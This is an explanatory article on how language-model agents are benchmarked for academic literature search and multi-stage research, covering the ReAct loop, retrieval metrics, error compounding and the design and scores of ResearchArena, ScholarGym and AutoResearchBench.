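# Evaluating language-model agents on multi-stage academic research

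## What a multi-stage research task asks that a single question does not

Academic researchers search the literature on a problem, select the relevant papers, organise them, plan a study, carry it out and revise it after criticism. Software built on large language models now attempts all of these stages, individually or in sequence, and research groups measure its performance with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Many older benchmarks for language models are exams. A research task differs from an exam in what the model has to do, what counts as correct and how far one mistake can spread.

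Unlike the request "collect the papers that test method M under condition C, and propose the next experiment", a question from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science, comes with everything the model needs beyond its training. The model reasons from what it learned in training and returns a letter, which a few lines of code compare with the answer key. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a single-turn test like this as a prompt, a response and grading logic. Current models have little room left to improve on the exam. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 96.0%.

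The research request leaves out most of what the exam question supplies. It comes with no papers, and the person asking may not know how many relevant papers exist, or whether any do. Proposing a new experiment also depends on finding those papers, since a model that misses the one paper where someone already ran the obvious experiment will probably propose it again.

### Agents, harnesses and the ReAct loop

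To carry out the research request, a language model has to work as an agent, which means it acts in a loop, choosing tool calls, reading the results and deciding what to do next. A tool call is a short structured text in which the model names a tool, such as a search engine, and supplies its inputs. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the harness runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and limits. Many benchmarks confine the search to a corpus, a fixed collection of papers. A trajectory is the full record of the agent's steps and tool results on one task.

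Any score reflects both the model and the harness, as Anthropic points out. (Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for something else, the software that runs a test suite and grades the outputs.) How the two divide the work can matter a good deal. *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of academic paper search, compared language models in a shared harness with just two tools. Search retrieves papers for a query that the model writes, and Expand adds the references and citing papers of a paper already found. The model chooses which calls to make. The harness scores each candidate for relevance, keeps the growing pool of papers and orders the final list, so it is partly responsible when the list is well ordered.

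The usual form of the loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name joins "reasoning" and "acting". Its agent cycles through a thought, an action and an observation. A thought is text that the model writes for its own later use. It changes nothing outside the model and returns no result, but it stays in the context and influences the next action. In the paper's tests on Wikipedia, the agent could search for a page, look up a string on that page, or finish with an answer. For the request about method M, the model might first reason that older papers use another name for condition C, then search for that name. After reading ten abstracts, it might notice that two report tests of M and follow the references of the more recent one.

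The early gains were modest. With PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, the loop scored 60.9% on checking claims against Wikipedia, compared with 56.3% for reasoning without any actions. On questions that need facts from several Wikipedia passages, it scored slightly lower than reasoning alone, at 27.4% against 29.4%. The failures are more informative than the scores. Yao and colleagues labelled a sample of trajectories from the second test by hand and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of the loop's. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of the loop's failures, including cases where the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and searches that returned nothing useful accounted for another 23%.

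*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes *ReAct*'s explanation of its own success. It attributes the performance in sequential decision tasks to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand, and finds no benefit from interleaving thoughts and actions as such. This is a serious objection to the claim that the format made models better planners, but it matters less for literature search. There the agent needs some loop anyway, because it cannot write a good second query until it has read the results of the first. The pattern is still standard. In *Deep Research of Deep Research*, a survey of automated research systems, Yu (2026) describes the typical agent as a loop in which the software calls the model, runs whatever tool the output specifies, adds the result to the context, and repeats this until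 a stopping condition is met.

Xiong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchBench*, a test of finding scientific papers, put this formally. At step t the agent is in the state

sₜ = (q, hₜ, Dₜ),

where q is the query, hₜ is the history of the interaction and Dₜ is the set of documents seen so far, a subset of the corpus D. From that state the agent either acts again, which lengthens the history and may enlarge Dₜ, or stops and returns a set of papers. The target is every paper in D that satisfies q. An exam question fits the same notation as a degenerate case: the history is empty, the model has seen no documents, and the only available move is to answer. In the research case the state contains neither the target set nor its size, and most of the difficulties below follow from that.

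### Web-browsing questions with one short answer

Some tests fall between the exam and the research request because the model must search, but only for a single fact. BrowseComp, a widely used example, has 1,266 questions on subjects from entertainment to geography. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), human writers made the questions hard to solve but gave them short answers that are easy to verify. The writers also confirmed that the models of the time could not answer them, with or without browsing.

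Unlike an exam, a multi-stage research task requires the agent to find the evidence, and one experiment isolates how much this can lower accuracy. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the live web with a corpus of 100,195 documents and kept the 830 questions for which human annotators could confirm a complete set of evidence. With all the supporting documents supplied, GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% of the questions correctly. When it had to find them with BM25, a classic keyword search method, its accuracy fell to 14.58%. The model and the questions were the same, so the drop of almost 79 percentage points came from the search. A better search tool raised accuracy to 35.42%.

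Those are 2025 models, and agents have since become very good at finding obscure facts on the web. OpenAI reports BrowseComp scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and between 87% and 91% for three other recent models. But unlike with the research request, an agent can usually tell when it has answered a BrowseComp question correctly. If a candidate answer fits every clue, it is almost certainly right and the agent can stop.

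### What the open-ended request adds

An agent asked for papers on method M doesn't know how many exist. Xiong, Luo and colleagues built this uncertainty into their test. In one part, 540 of the 600 queries have one matching paper and 60 have none. In the other, each query has between 2 and 34, with an average of 9.23. An agent that has found nine papers can't tell from its results whether a tenth exists. A query with no match is harder in one respect, because only a thorough search can support the conclusion that nothing matches, whereas a single paper can show that a match exists.

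The agent has to decide when to stop searching based on indirect evidence, such as several differently worded searches in a row that turn up nothing new. Stopping early leaves papers out, while continuing takes more time and money and turns up more borderline papers, some of which a careless agent will add to its list. Xiong, Luo and colleagues observed both faults in current models.

Early choices also limit later ones, unlike answers to separate exam questions. If the agent decides at the start that condition C means only the laboratory version, it will leave out the field studies, and the plan for the next experiment will have the same gap with nothing to indicate it. The user's earlier instructions can also constrain later work. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) takes 75 tasks from researchers' actual working sessions with agents, each cut at one request in the middle of a project.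 The agent receives a summary that covers an average of 10.3 earlier requests. In the paper's example, a request to fix a failed experiment may still require the agent to keep methodological choices from an earlier discussion of the design.

Finally, a multi-stage task may have more than one good output. *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow* (2025) describes a test set of ten topics, each with five surveys that human researchers posted within six months of one another. A benchmark that used only one of the five as the standard would penalize an agent for choosing the same papers as another of the teams. Proposals for a next experiment vary even more. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree on whether a synthesis is comprehensive. A common remedy is to have a human or a second language model grade the answer with a rubric, a list of criteria written for the task.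 Lin and colleagues write each criterion as a yes-or-no condition on the result and leave the method open, so that any valid solution can pass. This works better for checking whether a table reports all three runs than for judging whether an experiment is worth doing.

### Scoring a set of papers

Graders can score the first half of the request, the collection of papers, without judgement once they have a gold set, which is the set of papers that the benchmark counts as correct for the query. Suppose the gold set has five papers and the agent returns four, three of which are in the gold set. Precision is the share of the returned papers that are correct, here 3/4. Recall is the share of the gold set that the agent returned, here 3/5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2/3, and it is low when either is low. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of papers in both sets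 divided by the number in at least one of them, here 3/6.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 3 correct ÷ 4 returned | 0.75 |
| Recall | 3 correct ÷ 5 in the gold set | 0.60 |
| F1 | 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60) | 0.67 |
| IoU | 3 in both ÷ 6 in either | 0.50 |

An agent could reach a recall of 1 by returning the entire corpus, so benchmarks often count only the top of the list; Recall@100, for instance, counts the first 100 papers. It could reach a precision of 1 by returning a single paper it was sure of. F1 and IoU penalize both strategies. They rank any two answers to the same query in the same order, since IoU equals F1 ÷ (2 − F1), but IoU is lower except at 0 and 1. An IoU of 0.50 on one benchmark is equivalent to an F1 of 0.67 on another.

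None of these four measures accounts for the order of the papers, which matters to a reader with time for only two. *ResearchArena* (Kang and Xiong, 2024), a benchmark for the work that precedes a survey paper, uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) to account for order. Each paper has a gain that reflects its importance. In the usual form of the measure, the scorer divides the gain of the paper in position i by log₂(i + 1), so that the same paper counts for less further down the list. The scorer then adds up the results and divides the sum by the total that a perfect ordering of the gold set would give.

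Suppose two of the five gold papers in the example are central, with a gain of 2 each, and the other three are ordinary, with a gain of 1 each. The agent returns an ordinary paper, a wrong one, a central one and another ordinary one, in that order. Its sum is 1/1 + 0 + 2/2 + 1/2.32 = 2.43. A perfect list would place the two central papers before the three ordinary ones, for a sum of 4.58. The nDCG over five positions is therefore 2.43 ÷ 4.58 = 0.53. If the agent moves the central paper to the top of its list and the wrong one to the bottom, nDCG rises to 0.68, while precision, recall, F1 and IoU do not change.

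All five measures are accurate only if the gold set is complete. If the "wrong" paper in the example does test M under C and the benchmark's builders missed it, then the agent found four of the six relevant papers and made no errors, so its precision should have been 1 and its recall 0.67. Such omissions are harder to rule out than a wrong answer on a multiple-choice exam, which experts can check once, because nobody has read all the papers that a gold set leaves out of a corpus of millions.

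### How errors add up over several stages

Suppose the full job has five stages (search, selection, organisation, planning, execution) and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time. If failures are independent and the agent never corrects them, the chance that all five stages succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Raising each stage to 90% gives 59%. To complete the job 80% of the time, the agent would need nearly 96% at every stage.

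Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that if an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ, and its chance of success falls to s after about ln s ÷ ln p steps. An agent with a 99% success rate per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps, while one with a 99.5% rate has the same chance of completing about 138. A gain that looks negligible on a short test can therefore double the length of task an agent completes half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a similar model in continuous time. If an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute a human would need to do the task, the agent has a half-life, which is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

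Both treatments present this as a simplification, and real agents can do better or worse than it implies. They can do worse because one mistake makes later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a very simple task, looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total, and planted errors in the record of the model's earlier answers. The more errors the record held, the less accurate the later steps became. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less for current agents than for earlier ones. A similar effect still appears in realistic work, though. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 trajectories from software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. In the software and computer-use runs, where they had a label for every step, a step was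 roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong.

Length alone can also lower an agent's accuracy. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four experiments on two open reasoning models, comparing the same opening steps in a shorter and a longer task. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer task each time, and the largest single cause was the longer input lists. An agent that passes a stage 80% of the time as a stand-alone test may therefore pass it less often as part of a project.

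However, agents sometimes repair their mistakes. If an agent caught and fixed 30% of its stage failures before moving on, the 80% in the example would become 86%, and the 33% would become 47%. Measured repair rates are not high. Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs and never detected the error in 38.5%. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, later corrected about 19% of its erroneous steps in multi-turn tool tasks. Larger models probably do better.

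In Rahman and colleagues' data, whether agents recovered from mistakes depended on the task and on feedback from the environment. Software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway because the environment gave them plenty of feedback. Literature search provides much less feedback, since missing a paper triggers no error message. Mistakes are also harder to repair when their symptoms appear late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding trajectories in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later.

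Success can also exceed the simple product without any repair, because requests differ in difficulty. For example, half of all requests might be easy, with every stage certain to succeed, and half hard, with a 60% chance of success at each stage. The average stage would still succeed 80% of the time, but the agent would complete 54% of the requests, because the failures would be concentrated in the hard ones. Such differences in difficulty make real data harder to interpret. Ord has since concluded, from curves of success against task length, that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that these curves cannot establish this, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. The 33% is best taken as a reference point, and an agent's actual rate may be some way above or below it.

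Many benchmarks avoid the multiplication by testing one or a few stages at a time. Kang and Xiong separate search (finding the papers), selection (ranking them by importance) and organisation (arranging their subject in a hierarchy). Other tests cover planning, where the agent proposes a study, and continuation, where it takes over a project in progress. Lin and colleagues spread their tasks over seven kinds of work, from literature survey to writing. CycleResearcher, a system trained to write papers, includes review, the judging and revising of a finished paper, and uses a trained reviewer model as the judge.

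Testing each stage separately shows where an agent is weak, but it can also keep the agent's earlier errors from affecting later stages. In Kang and Xiong's organisation task, the agent can start from either the reference list of a published survey or the papers it found itself. The agent's search errors affect the result only in the second version.

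## ResearchArena: finding, ranking and organising the papers for a survey

ResearchArena, by Kang and Xiong, tests agents using published survey papers, which review the existing work on a topic. The agent gets a topic taken from a survey's title and searches a corpus of about 12 million full-text papers for material that could support a survey on it. The correct answers are the papers in the published survey's reference list. The agent then ranks what it found and, as a bonus task, builds a mind-map of the topic, a tree of headings and subheadings.

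If the corpus contained another survey of the same topic, the agent could copy that survey's references instead of searching. Kang and Xiong therefore limit the search to non-survey papers published before the survey in question.

### Building the test from published surveys

The papers come from the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus, a machine-readable collection covering many disciplines. The collection held 81.1 million papers, 8.1 million of them with full text, when *S2ORC* (2019) introduced it. Kang and Xiong used the February 2024 release, which has full text for about 12 million papers.

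Kang and Xiong selected surveys by looking for papers with the word "survey" in the title. GPT-4 then read each title and abstract and rejected about 85% of the candidates. Its instructions excluded papers that rely on outside data, such as questionnaire results. The title filter misses most surveys in medicine, which are usually titled "review" or "systematic review". If the same filter is used to exclude surveys from the agent's search, the agent can still find many of those reviews. This matters little for the methods that Kang and Xiong tested, which never look at a paper's bibliography, but an agent that follows references could find many of the papers it needs in one such review.

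The next step links each survey to the papers it cites. Kang and Xiong dropped 406 surveys with no detectable bibliography and another 1,635 with no accessible references. The finished dataset has 7,952 surveys. A trained classifier then labels each reference as influential or not, and the ranking task uses these labels as its standard. Kang and Xiong do not report checking the labels manually.

To build the mind-maps, GPT-4 picked the figure in each survey most likely to show a taxonomy and converted it to a nested list. In one example, the heading "Pre-trained Models" has a branch called "Masked LM", which contains BERT and RoBERTa. This produced 1,884 maps, most three to seven levels deep.

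Kang and Xiong checked 100 papers by hand. They judged 94 to be real surveys, 78 to have a map with the correct hierarchy and 70 to have a map relevant to the survey's topic. Their paper-by-paper results show that only 57 of the maps passed both tests. The 94% may be too high for the dataset as a whole, because the sample probably came from the surveys with maps, and a paper with a taxonomy figure is more likely to be a real survey. Fewer than a quarter of the surveys in the dataset have a map, but every paper in the sample has a verdict on its map.

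### Two retrievers and five search methods

An agent in ResearchArena searches by sending a query to a retriever, a program that returns papers ranked by how well they match it. Kang and Xiong ran every search method with two retrievers, BM25 and BGE.

BM25 matches words. In its usual form, the score of a document d for a query q is

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k + 1) ÷ [f(t, d) + k × (1 − b + b × |d| ÷ L)],

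where the sum runs over the words t in the query, f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in d, |d| is the length of the document, L is the average length, and k and b are constants. IDF(t) is larger for rarer words. A match on a rare word therefore counts for more than a match on a common one, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a long document gets less credit for the same number of matches. But a query for "neural network pruning" gives no credit to a paper that only speaks of "removing redundant weights".

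BGE can match those two phrases. It is a neural network that converts a text into an embedding, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The retriever returns the papers whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

TITLE, the simplest of the five search methods, sends the survey's title to the retriever in lower case, without using a language model. ZERO-SHOT asks GPT-4 to write one query from the title. DECOMPOSER asks GPT-4 to break the topic into sub-questions and write a query for each, then merges the results with reciprocal rank fusion. This technique gives a paper 1 ÷ (c + r) points for each list it appears in, where r is its position and c is a constant, usually 60. A paper that is third on two lists gets 2/63, or 0.032, and ranks above a paper that is first on one list and missing from the other, which gets 1/61, or 0.016. The worked example in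 DECOMPOSER's prompt is about whether the death penalty should be legal, which is unlike an academic survey topic.

Kang and Xiong class the remaining two methods as agents because both use earlier results to decide what to search for next. SELF-RAG retrieves some papers, judges which are relevant and uses those to refine its final query. STORM, designed to write Wikipedia-style articles, simulates conversations in which a language model asks about the topic from several perspectives and collects answers from sources. Kang and Xiong counted every paper retrieved during these conversations as one that STORM had found.

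### How the search methods scored

All the scores were low. The table gives the results for the first 100 papers.

| Method | Recall@100, BM25 | Recall@100, BGE | Precision@100, BM25 | Precision@100, BGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TITLE | 0.134 | 0.270 | 0.029 | 0.059 |
| ZERO-SHOT | 0.125 | 0.229 | 0.026 | 0.046 |
| DECOMPOSER | 0.143 | 0.255 | 0.031 | 0.054 |
| SELF-RAG | 0.121 | 0.226 | 0.026 | 0.046 |
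| STORM | 0.069 | 0.144 | 0.013 | 0.021 |

The best combination, TITLE with BGE, found an average of about six gold-set papers in its first 100 results, with a recall of 27%. This suggests that a typical gold set has only about 20 papers (6 / 0.27). Even a perfect search would then have a Precision@100 of about 0.2, so the low precision is partly due to the small gold sets. They don't explain the low recall, because a perfect search could still reach 100%.

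With BGE, a neural retriever that does not search by keyword, TITLE beats the other four methods on all four discovery measures (recall and precision at 10 and at 100). With BM25, which does search by keyword, DECOMPOSER beats TITLE on all four, though only slightly (0.143 to 0.134 in Recall@100 and 0.0434 to 0.0424 in Recall@10). These results support a narrower claim than Kang and Xiong's conclusion that methods based on language models do worse than "simpler keyword-based retrieval methods". One possible explanation for the difference between retrievers is that several differently worded queries help a retriever that matches exact words, while an embedding of the title already covers most of the rewordings.

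The choice of retriever mattered more than the source of the query. Switching from BM25 to BGE doubled TITLE's recall, and even ZERO-SHOT and SELF-RAG did far better with BGE than any method did with BM25.

The agents' poor results are also partly due to how Kang and Xiong set them up. SELF-RAG finishes with a single query, much like ZERO-SHOT, and scores almost the same. STORM came last in Recall@100 with both retrievers, but with BGE its Recall@10 was 0.098, second only to TITLE's 0.101. Its list got worse further down, as expected, because the papers stay in the order they were found. Unlike the agents in ScholarQuest, none of the five methods could follow the references of a paper it had found.

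### Newer models

The language-model results in the table come from methods of 2023 and 2024, mostly with GPT-4. The Kang and Xiong version published in November 2025 adds that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 had slightly better zero-shot performance. DeepSeek-R1 is itself nearly two years old, so the benchmark's published scores give little idea of what current agents could do on it. (*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* also reports results under the name ResearchArena, but there the name refers to an unrelated harness in which coding agents carry out whole research projects.)

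*ScholarGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with newer models. Each model searches a corpus of 570,000 papers in up to five rounds. In each round, the model plans sub-queries, sends them to the retriever and decides from titles and abstracts which papers to keep. It then uses what it learned to plan the next round. The baseline resembles TITLE, because it submits the research question once, unchanged, and then applies the same relevance check.

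In ScholarGym, repeated search with BM25 raised the F1 of Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, from 0.098 to 0.285, and that of the smaller Qwen3-8B from 0.069 to 0.231. These gains are much larger than those of DECOMPOSER, which writes all its queries before getting any results, whereas the models in ScholarGym can adapt their search to the results. They also get many more candidates than the baseline, which probably explains part of the gain. The result weakens the claim that language models are worse than simple search, although it was obtained with BM25, the retriever with which decomposition already helped in ResearchArena.

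Larger models did better still. Shen and colleagues report a recall of 0.837 and a precision of 0.305 for GPT-5.2, and 0.950 and 0.199 for Gemini 3 Pro. The recall figures don't measure how many of a survey's references these models could find, because the questions are narrower than survey topics and have 1.9 correct papers on average. No model's F1 exceeded 0.087 on a separate set of 100 hard questions, but Shen and colleagues chose those questions because every model had done badly on them.

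### Ranking the papers

For the selection task, Kang and Xiong score the order of each list against the influential-citation labels, using nDCG and mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A list's reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of its first relevant paper (0.25 if that paper comes fourth), and MRR is the average over all topics. TITLE with BGE had the best results, with an nDCG@100 of 0.202 and an MRR of 0.382, compared with 0.127 and 0.321 for STORM with BGE. With BM25, DECOMPOSER again beat TITLE on every measure.

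The methods finish in nearly the same order as in the search task because none of them judges importance separately. Kang and Xiong rank the papers by the retriever's similarity scores or, for STORM, by the order in which it found them. Ranking by similarity can place a minor paper that closely matches the title above a foundational one that barely mentions the topic's current name. None of the baselines has a language model read the candidates and reorder them by importance, which would be an obvious test. The scores therefore measure search a second time, with more weight on the top of the list, and give almost no evidence about whether a language model can tell which papers matter.

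### Scoring the mind-maps

In both versions of the mind-map task, with and without the survey's references, Kang and Xiong compare the agent's map with the one extracted from the survey. They use three measures, two for the wording of the headings and one for the shape of the tree.

Heading Soft Recall gives partial credit for headings with similar meanings. It starts from a soft count of the headings in a set S:

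C(S) = Σᵢ 1 ÷ Σⱼ Sim(sᵢ, sⱼ),

where Sim is the similarity of two headings' embeddings. Two unrelated headings count as 2, two identical ones as 1, and two near-synonyms as slightly more than 1. If A is the set of headings in the original map and B the set in the agent's map, their overlap is C(A) + C(B) − C(A ∪ B), in the same way that the overlap of two ordinary sets is the sum of their sizes minus the size of their union.

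Kang and Xiong's formula divides the overlap by C(B), the soft count of the agent's map, so it measures precision. Recall would divide by C(A), the soft count of the original. If the original has ten unrelated headings and the agent returns just one of them, the formula as printed gives 1, while recall is 0.1. The printed formula may be a misprint, but the difference is large enough to make the reported scores hard to interpret.

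Heading Entity Recall is the share of named entities, such as "BERT", in the original map's headings that also appear in the agent's map. A separate program extracts the entities from the headings.

Tree Semantic Distance measures structure, and a lower score is better. It is based on tree edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into another. Kang and Xiong don't count edits between headings whose embeddings have a similarity above 0.8, so renaming "Pruning" to "Network pruning" probably wouldn't add to the distance.

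| Method | Given the survey's references? | Heading Soft Recall | Heading Entity Recall | Tree Semantic Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUSTERING | Yes | 0.607 | 0.210 | 45.7 |
| STORM | Yes | 0.733 | 0.310 | 60.0 |
| FEW-SHOT | No | 0.841 | 0.245 | 49.8 |
| STORM with BM25 | No | 0.794 | 0.294 | 66.7 |
| STORM with BGE | No | 0.784 | 0.269 | 65.9 |

CLUSTERING organises the papers without a language model, grouping them by the similarity of their embeddings and labelling each group with its most distinctive word or phrase. FEW-SHOT shows GPT-4 a few example maps and asks it for a new one on the topic, without supplying any papers. Kang and Xiong used the headings of STORM's article outline as its map.

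CLUSTERING has the worst headings but the best structure, while STORM has the best entity recall but the worst structure. The likely reason is the length of their outlines. Tree Semantic Distance counts edits without adjusting for the size of the trees, so it can favour an outline just for being short. If the original has 20 nodes and the agent's outline has 80, at least 60 deletions are necessary unless the extra headings qualify for free edits. Entity recall can favour long outlines because they have more chances to mention the right entities.

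FEW-SHOT has the highest Heading Soft Recall, ahead of STORM with the survey's own references, although it read nothing. GPT-4 evidently knew enough about many topics to produce plausible headings from memory, so a high score on this measure is not evidence that an agent organised the literature it found. None of the three measures checks whether the agent put a given paper under the right heading. Small differences between methods also mean little, because 43 of the 100 sampled reference maps were either wrongly structured or off topic.

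### Survey reference lists as gold sets

Kang and Xiong's answer key has a large practical advantage because experts have already chosen the papers, so researchers can build a benchmark with thousands of topics without hiring anyone to label them. The drawbacks are that much of each list is missing from the corpus and that the lists were never meant to be complete.

Only about 17% of the surveys have at least half of their references in the corpus, mainly because publishers do not permit access to the full text. The estimated 20 gold papers per topic are far fewer than most surveys cite, which suggests that the gold sets contain only the available references. If so, an agent's recall measures how well it finds openly accessible papers, and its recall on other papers may differ. Kang and Xiong also acknowledge that expert authors overlook relevant papers.

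In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) examined how far human reference lists depart from topical relevance, using 250 computer science papers from June 2025. Most of these were not surveys, and a survey's references may be more closely tied to its topic. A model judge rated 51% of the cited papers as moderately relevant or better, compared with 86% and 88% for lists of the same length from the two best automatic ranking methods. The human authors were also more likely to cite themselves or a co-author, at 5.1% of citations compared with roughly 2%.

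This does not mean that the automatic lists were better, because the judge had only the title and abstract of each cited paper. That gave it little basis for crediting citations to software libraries or standard training methods, which authors have good reasons to include. The ranking methods used the same titles and abstracts, which probably made the judge's grades more likely to agree with their rankings. Sahu and colleagues had not compared the judge's grades with those of human readers. The study does show that authors cite papers for reasons other than topic, and a search agent given only a topic has no way to infer those reasons.

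The same study suggests that low recall against reference lists extends beyond 2024 models. Sahu and colleagues built a search pipeline that reads the full text of a paper, writes keyword queries and then follows the references of the papers it finds. When it could return 10,000 candidates, it recovered more than 80% of the human list, compared with less than 20% for keyword search alone. Within the first 100, its best version found 22%. Two existing paper-search systems, PaSa and ScholarQA, found 7% and 14%, though they had only the abstract as input. The corpora and inputs differ too much for a direct comparison with TITLE's 27%, but Sahu and colleagues' pipeline retrieved most of the cited papers and ranked most of those below the first 100.

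## Tests of finding papers that meet stated conditions

A survey's reference list is an uncertain answer key because authors cite papers for reasons that an agent can't infer from the topic. Other benchmarks state the conditions in the query, so that a grader can check each paper against them. Some set an identification task, in which a set of clues fits a single paper and the agent must name it. Others set a collection task, in which the agent must return every paper that meets the conditions. (*Inspire* (2026) tests search for an open problem, where the agent has to decide for itself what counts as relevant.)

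Early tests compared retrievers more than agents. *LitSearch* (2024) has 597 questions, some based on citations in published papers and others written by researchers. Embedding models did best, and GPT-4o improved the results further by reordering the papers. Some questions were too easy because they shared many words with the target paper. Agents followed in 2025. PaSa, as *WisPaper* (2025) describes it, calls search tools, reads papers and follows citations. *SPAR* (2025) divides similar work among several agents, without special training. *PaperScout* (2026) trains a model to choose at each step between making a new query and looking at a paper's references, with rewards for newly found relevant papers.

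### How AutoResearchBench builds its questions

*AutoResearchBench* (Xiong, Luo and colleagues, April 2026) has 600 identification questions, called Deep Research, and 400 collection queries, called Wide Research, all in computer science. The agent searches more than three million papers from the preprint server arXiv.

An identification question starts from a target paper, typically one with 10 to 100 citations, which a model is unlikely to know from its training. Annotators read the full text and collect clues that a casual reader would miss, such as a secondary choice of method, a step in a proof or the authors' affiliations. They avoid the paper's main claims and the names of its datasets. Some clues concern a paper that the target cites, so the agent may have to identify that paper first.

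The annotators then reword the clues, leaving out the name of the research area and paraphrasing the details so that a keyword search no longer leads to the paper. Finally, they delete any clue that isn't needed to identify the target paper uniquely. Without any one of the remaining clues, at least one other paper would also fit, so an agent that ignores a clue can settle on the wrong paper.

The annotators create the 60 questions with no answer by changing one core condition, such as the method, the date or an author, so that no paper in the corpus fits. The original target presumably still meets the other conditions, so an agent could easily return it by mistake.

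One published example has three clues:

- An author of the work had earlier posted a preprint on predicting ordered points along elongated visual structures, to capture unusual configurations better.
- A core algorithm sorts continuous observations into a finite set of candidates, and it measures how much two of them differ with a reference shape whose sides are one unit long.
- The three directions in which the learned vectors vary most account for about a third of their total variance.

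The solution published with the question starts with the guess that the elongated structures are lane markings on a road and the unusual configurations are rare road layouts. An agent can then search for preprints on lane detection, list their authors and look through those authors' other papers for the algorithm. Finally, it can confirm a candidate by checking the full text for the variance, which is nearly useless as a search term. The algorithm clue alone isn't much better, since a great many papers sort continuous data into groups.

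A successful run by Claude Opus depended on such guesses. The question mentioned a "computational matching task". The agent tried template matching and stereo matching without success, then tried optical flow, which means estimating motion between video frames. That search found a paper called LiteFlowNet. The agent then looked for its successors and chose LiteFlowNet3, the correct answer, after 13 turns of the loop.

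Xiong, Luo and colleagues also removed questions that were too easy. GPT-5.4 turned each question into several search queries, and the team discarded the question if these led straight to the target. They also discarded it if an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash solved it, or if a person solved it within ten minutes. The scores therefore measure performance on questions that good models had recently failed, and are weak evidence of how often an agent would find a paper that a researcher half remembers.

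To write the collection queries, a language model identifies attributes that several papers share and combines them into conditions. One query asks for papers from 2022 to 2025 that apply language models to socially sensitive tasks with little or no retraining, compare them with strong baselines of other kinds, and test their robustness. To complete the gold sets, three models read the full text of 20,251 candidates and accepted 24% of them. Human experts checked samples, and the team repeated the process for any query where fewer than 75% of the sampled papers met the conditions. A gold set could pass this check and still contain quite a few wrong papers, and people could disagree about whether a paper meets a condition such as "strong baselines".

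### The April 2026 scores

Every model in the main comparison scored below 10% on both tasks. The table shows six of the thirteen.

| Model | Identification accuracy | Turns | Collection IoU | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.39% | 28.1 | 6.56% | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.93% | 24.4 | 9.31% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.44% | 6.1 | 8.12% | 3.7 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 6.80% | 22.9 | 7.87% | 4.2 |
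| Kimi-K2.5 | 4.69% | 27.0 | 6.23% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.21% | 28.8 | 7.70% | 6.3 |

An agent that always answered "none" would have scored 10% on identification, higher than any of the agents tested. The scoring formula counts an empty answer as correct when no paper fits, which is the case for 10% of the questions. The published scores don't separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so they don't show how many target papers Claude Opus 4.6 found.

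The harness probably accounts for part of the difficulty. It gives the agent only a search tool, which returns a language model's summary of a passage from the beginning of each paper. The clues, however, often come from appendices and details deep in the text, so an agent that had the right paper in its results would often have had no way to confirm it.

Xiong, Luo and colleagues also tested three complete products, which the headline figure of 9.39% does not include, on a random sample of 50 questions. OpenAI's GPT Deep Research answered 11 correctly (22%), Google's AI Studio with Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 7 (14%), and alphaXiv, a research assistant for scientific papers, answered none. The sample is small, but 22% is more than twice the best score in the main comparison. The products had no such advantage at collection, where their IoU was between 4% and 5%.

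### Whether more effort helps

Taking more turns was not associated with higher accuracy. GPT-5.4 answered more identification questions correctly than DeepSeek-V3.2, though it averaged 6.1 turns per question and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 28.8. This comparison can't show that extra turns wouldn't help a given agent. The harness stops every run at 30 turns, so an average near 30 mostly means the agent ran out of turns before settling on an answer.

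In the collection task, long searches brought in many wrong papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 19 turns and had the highest recall of the six models with published figures, at 34%, but its precision was only 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after fewer than five turns, with a recall of 18% and a precision of 17%, and had a much better IoU.

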